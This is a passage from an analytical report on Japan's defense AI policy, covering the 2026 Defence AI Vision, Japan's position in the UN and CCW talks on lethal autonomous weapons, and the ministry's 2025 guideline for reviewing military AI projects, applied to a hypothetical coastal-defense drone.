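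The ministry also replaced its 2024 AI policy before the revision was complete, releasing the new Defence AI Vision on 27 November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry's new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026), most of the uses are familiar, including radar and satellite analysis, cyber defense, logistics and unmanned assets. The wording on the human role is stronger than in the 2024 policy, which required human involvement. The new policy makes it a principle that "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility". The ministry also tells staff not to accept AI recommendations blindly.

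The ministry also newly emphasizes independence. It wants its AI to work with that of allies, but also to choose its own systems, control important data and avoid depending too much on one supplier. These aims may conflict, because the easiest way to work with American forces would often be to buy what they use.

According to a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, *日本拟年内修订"安保三文件"* (2026), the government was aiming as of 4 December 2026 to complete the revision on 18 December, after a panel of experts had reported the week before. The 2022 documents remain in force until the revision is complete.

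### The critics

Chinese commentators regard the revision as a step towards military expansion. *The expansionist essence of Japan's revision of the 'Three Security Documents'* (2026), an article on the Chinese military website China Military, describes it as a redesign of Japan's military capabilities and strategic position. CCTV cites analysts who say Japan keeps going beyond its "exclusively defense-oriented" policy, under which it may use force only after an attack and only as far as necessary. CCTV's examples are counterstrike missiles, higher spending, and a possible exception to Japan's ban on letting nuclear weapons into the country.

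The ministry replies in the white paper that the defense-oriented policy still applies. It argues that Japan is responding to other countries, above all China, which has increased its defense budget rapidly for more than 30 years without being open about it.

The critics have a better case on missiles than on AI. MP-IDSA notes that many analysts think Tomahawk cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons are giving Japan an offensive force. Most of the SHIELD drones are for attacking ships, boats and vehicles that have landed, which is what a country defending islands would need. The long-range types are harder to classify, because a drone that can reach a warship far out at sea could be useful for more than coastal defense.

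MP-IDSA also sees a tension between automating more and keeping enough people, and expects the balance to be critical. The SDF has only about 90 percent of the personnel it wants. The ministry sees little choice. Japan Ministry of Defense's *Transformation of Defense Capabilities* (2026), a briefing for the revision, calls a fall in SDF numbers unavoidable in the medium to long term.

But unmanned equipment still needs people to launch, repair and supervise it, and AI needs the specialists that the ministry said it lacked in 2024. If every drone needs its own operator, thousands of drones could make the shortage worse. The savings in personnel therefore depend on how many drones one person can safely handle, which the published descriptions of SHIELD do not specify.

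In April 2026 the Defense Science and Technology Board, the ministry's scientific advisers, published *指揮統制支援と無人アセットへのAI活用推進* (2026), which carries a notice that it is not the ministry's official view. The board writes that the United States has already committed itself to operations that assume the use of AI. For Japan, it gives top priority to combining information from all domains at once and commanding the forces as a whole, rather than having each service run its own operations, as they traditionally have.

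The ministry has done part of this. The SDF set up a joint operations command in 2025, and the 2024 AI policy includes a plan to move the services' main information systems to a shared cloud. But each system will move only when it is due for replacement, so some of the data an AI command system needs may stay in separate systems for years.

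## Autonomous weapons: the white papers, the UN talks and Japan's own rules

In its 2019 and 2020 white papers, Japan's Ministry of Defense reported that some people expected drones to develop into lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), but it did not give Japan's own view. By 2026 Japan was acquiring drones that can find and attack ships. The ministry does not mention LAWS in its summary of "new ways of warfare" in the English pamphlet for the 2026 white paper. The pamphlet leaves out most of the full paper, so the omission shows only that the ministry did not count LAWS among its main points.

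Japan's diplomats have explained at the UN talks in Geneva since the late 2010s which autonomous weapons the country would refuse to build. In 2025 the defense ministry turned their position into rules for its own development projects. Both are better sources on these limits than the white paper.

### Japan's position in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework treaty with 128 parties. Its rules on particular weapons are in separate protocols, which bind only the states that accept them. The parties began to discuss LAWS in 2014 and set up a group of governmental experts in 2017. They decide by consensus, so any state can block a decision.

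In a March 2019 working paper, Japan told the group that it had no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons and that meaningful human control was essential. That November the group adopted eleven guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war, applies to LAWS and that people remain responsible for their use. From 2022 Japan submitted joint papers with the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, South Korea, Poland and others. The 2023 joint paper set out draft articles that used existing humanitarian law to divide autonomous weapons into prohibited and regulated ones.

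Japan gave a fuller account of its position in May 2024, after the UN asked member states for their views. Japan's delegation to the Conference on Disarmament summarised the paper in slides of January 2025. Japan describes the weapons under discussion as those that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets with lethal force without further action by an operator. It does not reject all of them. It holds that no country should develop or use:

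- weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, for example because they are indiscriminate by nature;
- fully autonomous lethal weapons beyond human involvement, meaning that no appropriate level of human judgment goes into their use and that they cannot operate within a responsible human chain of command.

Japan's pledge not to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons is therefore narrower than it sounds. Suppose a commander sends a drone to a stretch of sea for two hours with orders to attack landing ships, and the drone picks a ship by itself. That drone matches Japan's description of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Japan would reject it unless the commander's choice of area, time and type of target amounted to an appropriate level of human judgment, and Japan has not defined "appropriate".

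Japan says it aims to balance humanitarian concerns and security. On the humanitarian side, it asks states to review new weapons for legality, reduce bias, monitor systems that keep learning, and build in safeguards against unintended results. On the security side, it argues that autonomy with human involvement reduces human error and the number of people needed. Japan's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to that year's CCW meeting, adds that the balance matters more now because the security environment is severe. The paper does not explain how to strike that balance when the two aims conflict.

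### The votes and the 2026 talks

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so it is the natural place for treaty supporters to press their case. In December 2023 it adopted an Austrian resolution asking the Secretary-General for a report on LAWS, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. Japan voted in favour with the rest of the G7, Russia and India voted against, and China and Israel abstained. In his 2024 report, the Secretary-General repeated his call for a legally binding agreement by 2026.

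Japan did not take up the call. In its submission, it had asked for "effective rules" instead of legally binding provisions, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). It argued that rules work only if the major states, including those with advanced technology, agree to them, so the talks should stay in the CCW. It used the phrase "effective rules" again in its 2025 working paper.

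The expert group finished its three-year mandate on 4 September 2026 with a report that all its members accepted. The report describes LAWS much as Japan does, but excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out an attack chooses the specific target and the time. It calls for responsible human command, for limits on the types of target, the duration and the area of an operation, and for ways to switch a weapon off where feasible. It also calls for measures against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Japan's 2024 paper already contained most of these points, or similar ones. Three days later, in *Statement delivered by Ambassador ICHIKAWA Tomiko*, Ichikawa (2026) called the outcome "remarkable" and asked for further work in the CCW towards "rules that can command consensus".

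The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) was less satisfied, pointing out that the group had mostly restated general principles of humanitarian law and had not agreed on what any prohibition should cover. It wanted bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour users cannot predict.

On 29 October the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the CCW parties to move on to negotiations. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Japan did not join the United States, its main ally, in voting against, though the two had been on the same side in 2023.

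When the CCW's Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, Le Poidevin (2026), in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, reported that both countries looked set to resist talks on binding rules. The main proposals differed in form as well as speed:

| Proposal or decision | Result | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 |
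| Austria, Mexico and five others | New protocol | Draft in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft in 2028 |
| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 |

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text weakened during the last night. At about 2 a.m. it still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold favours a treaty and calls the result a setback, but the adopted text supports the main point because it does not contain the word "negotiate". The expert group will meet for ten days a year and must recommend by 2028 whether the instrument should be a binding protocol.

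This is close to what Ichikawa requested in September, which was more work in the same forum, by consensus and based on the group's report. It also means the Secretary-General's deadline will pass without a treaty. 日本時事新聞 found no statement by Japan at the conference in the published documents, so it is unclear how hard Japan worked for this outcome.

### The 2025 guideline

In June 2025 the Ministry of Defense published its *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development*, which it had promised in its AI policy the year before. The guideline was meant to control the risks of AI in defense equipment and to let companies know in advance what the ministry would accept. It draws on Japan's 2024 paper on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) and on the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a non-binding American initiative of 2023 that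 58 states, including Japan, had endorsed by the end of 2024.

The guideline mainly covers projects to build prototypes, from the first concept to the end of development. As in the 2024 policy, "AI" means machine learning, so the guideline doesn't cover a weapon that homes on a target by fixed rules, even if people have little or no role in the attack.

The project's staff first determine whether the AI's output affects any function with destructive power. If it does not, the project is low-risk, as software that predicts when an engine needs repair normally would be, and the staff check it themselves at ordinary progress meetings. If it does, the project goes to a legal and policy review.

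The **legal and policy review** takes place before the project begins. The reviewers include legal experts and belong to the body that makes the ministry's overall decisions on AI equipment. They examine the planned functions and uses against the main rules of humanitarian law, as set out in the Japanese text from Japan's Ministry of Defense. They ask whether the weapon can tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and attack only military targets. They also ask whether the concept prevents attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, allows precautions at every stage from choosing the target to the attack itself, and prevents unnecessary suffering.

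The reviewers then ask whether an appropriate level of human judgment is involved, whether the weapon will operate within a responsible human chain of command, and whether it is a fully autonomous lethal weapon. The ministry cancels any project that fails either the legal or the policy requirement. A project that passes both becomes a high-risk project and goes on to technical review.

**Technical review.** A panel of AI specialists from inside the ministry examines the project at several points, such as before it starts, before approval of the design, before testing and before operation. It consults outside experts when it needs to. The seven requirements are broad:

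| Requirement | What the panel asks |
|---|---|
| Human responsibility | Can operators intervene at the right time, and are their duties and the AI's role clear? |
| Operators' understanding | Can operators learn how the system behaves, avoid relying on it too much, and correct faults? |
| Fairness | Are there standards for the data, and does bias stay within an acceptable level? |
| Transparency | Can someone later check the data, methods and algorithms, and who must answer for them? |
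| Reliability | Do the tests use several measures and data that resemble real operations? Is the system secure? |
| Safety | Does the design reduce the risk of malfunctions and serious accidents? |
| Law | Are there measures to keep use within international law, Japanese law and internal rules? |

An appendix suggests tools from a US Defense Department toolkit. One is a nine-question test of how far people trust a system. Another is software that detects when incoming data no longer resemble the training data.

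The plan must provide for human judgment within a chain of command, and the design must let operators understand and control the system. The ministry asks for human intervention at an "appropriate" time and to an "appropriate" degree, but it leaves reviewers to decide what those words mean and does not require a person to approve each attack. It describes the rule against fully autonomous lethal weapons as current policy, which it may revise if international talks produce ideas that Japan thinks it should adopt.

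The ministry restated the pledge in its Defence AI Vision of November 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's *防衛省がAI活用の新指針、5原則の1番目は「判断と責任は人間」 完全自律型の致死性兵器は「開発の意図ない」* (2026), the ministry wants people to do more than check what the AI produces. They should set its purpose and the limits of its authority, supervise it according to the risk, and intervene when necessary. This requires more of commanders before an operation but could require less of them at the moment of an attack, because they might be able to stop a strike without having to approve it. The ministry left it to later plans to specify where supervision must take place in particular missions.

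The guideline is also weak on enforcement. The Japan Times noted that ministry officials do the screening and that its value depends on how much companies disclose about AI they regard as their intellectual property. The guideline does not require the ministry to publish its review results. For projects already under way in June 2025, the ministry decides case by case what to apply. This matters because the examples in the Ministry of Defense's summary slides, *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025), include a combat-support vessel begun in fiscal 2024 and research on AI for drones begun in fiscal 2022.

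### A SHIELD drone under the guideline

SHIELD, the planned coastal defense system, includes drones that "detect, identify and strike" ships. Suppose a Japanese company develops such a drone for the ministry, using machine learning to recognise ships in camera images.

The project is easy to sort because the program's output helps determine what the drone hits, so it needs a legal and policy review. The reviewers would ask how the drone distinguishes a landing ship from a ferry or a fishing boat in bad weather, what it does when the identification is uncertain, and who weighs the risk to civilians on nearby vessels.

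A drone should easily pass the test of human judgment if an operator sees the picture and approves the strike. The guideline's wording is ambiguous about a drone that attacks on its own within an area and time set by a commander. The ministry could argue that the commander has made the important decisions, and the limits resemble those in the expert group's 2026 report. A critic could answer that nobody has judged whether the particular ship being attacked is a lawful target.

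The technical panel would then test the recognition program on data resembling real operations, which could be difficult because the ministry is unlikely to have many pictures of an invasion fleet under fire. The panel would also check that operators can take control. Far out at sea, operators would need a radio link to do this, and an enemy would try to jam it, as both armies do in Ukraine.

If the link fails, the drone could return, circle, or carry on with the attack. In its public description of SHIELD, the ministry doesn't say which, or whether a person approves each strike. The omission matters more because the ministry says in the AI Vision that it will consider how drone missions can continue after communications fail.

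The type of drone that defends radar sites attacks other drones. Its AI would affect a destructive function, so it too would need a legal and policy review. But its targets have no crews, and the policy rule covers only lethal weapons, so the ministry might accept more autonomy for this drone than for one that attacks crewed ships, though wreckage can still kill people on the ground.

The procedure might not apply if the ministry bought a finished product, because the guideline covers research and development. Japan already buys some drones ready-made, such as the V-Bat for its ships. The AI Vision requires compliance with humanitarian law from research through to operation, so the principle applies to purchases too. But the guideline does not provide a review for them with set questions and the power to cancel.

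### The argument over a ban

Japan is accused of avoiding a ban to keep its technological options open, and its own papers partly support this. Japan argues for the military value of autonomy, has promised only that it does not "intend" to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons, and can revise the rule that puts the promise into practice. It also insists on consensus, which, as Løvold points out, gives the United States and Russia a veto over binding rules in the CCW. Japanese civil society is also pressing for faster action. World Tribune's *SGI Calls for Early Regulation of Autonomous Weapons* (2026) excerpts a July 2026 statement in which Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organisation with its roots in Japan, appealed for early regulation.

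The government replies that a treaty without the main military powers would do little good. This is a serious argument for Japan. North Korea and Russia voted against negotiations in October 2026 and China abstained, so a protocol might bind Japan but none of these three neighbours. 日本時事新聞 finds the government's position reasonable for that reason, but adds that much has changed since 2024 and that the government should explain whether it still holds this position before the next session, in March 2027.

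However, Japan belongs to the conventions against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, although the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. Ichikawa promised continued support for both in the same statement that asked for consensus on LAWS. Concern about who would take part therefore cannot fully explain Japan's position on LAWS. Another likely reason is that the ministry expects to depend on unmanned weapons as recruits become scarcer.

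Japan may be keeping that option open in good faith, since it states the security half of its "balance" openly. A treaty that banned only what Japan already rejects would also change little for it. The ICRC's two proposals go further, but they would affect SHIELD unequally. Most of the drones are meant to attack ships, boats and vehicles, so a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would probably not cover them. A ban on unpredictable weapons could be harder to meet, because it is difficult to show in advance how a machine-learning system will behave in new conditions.
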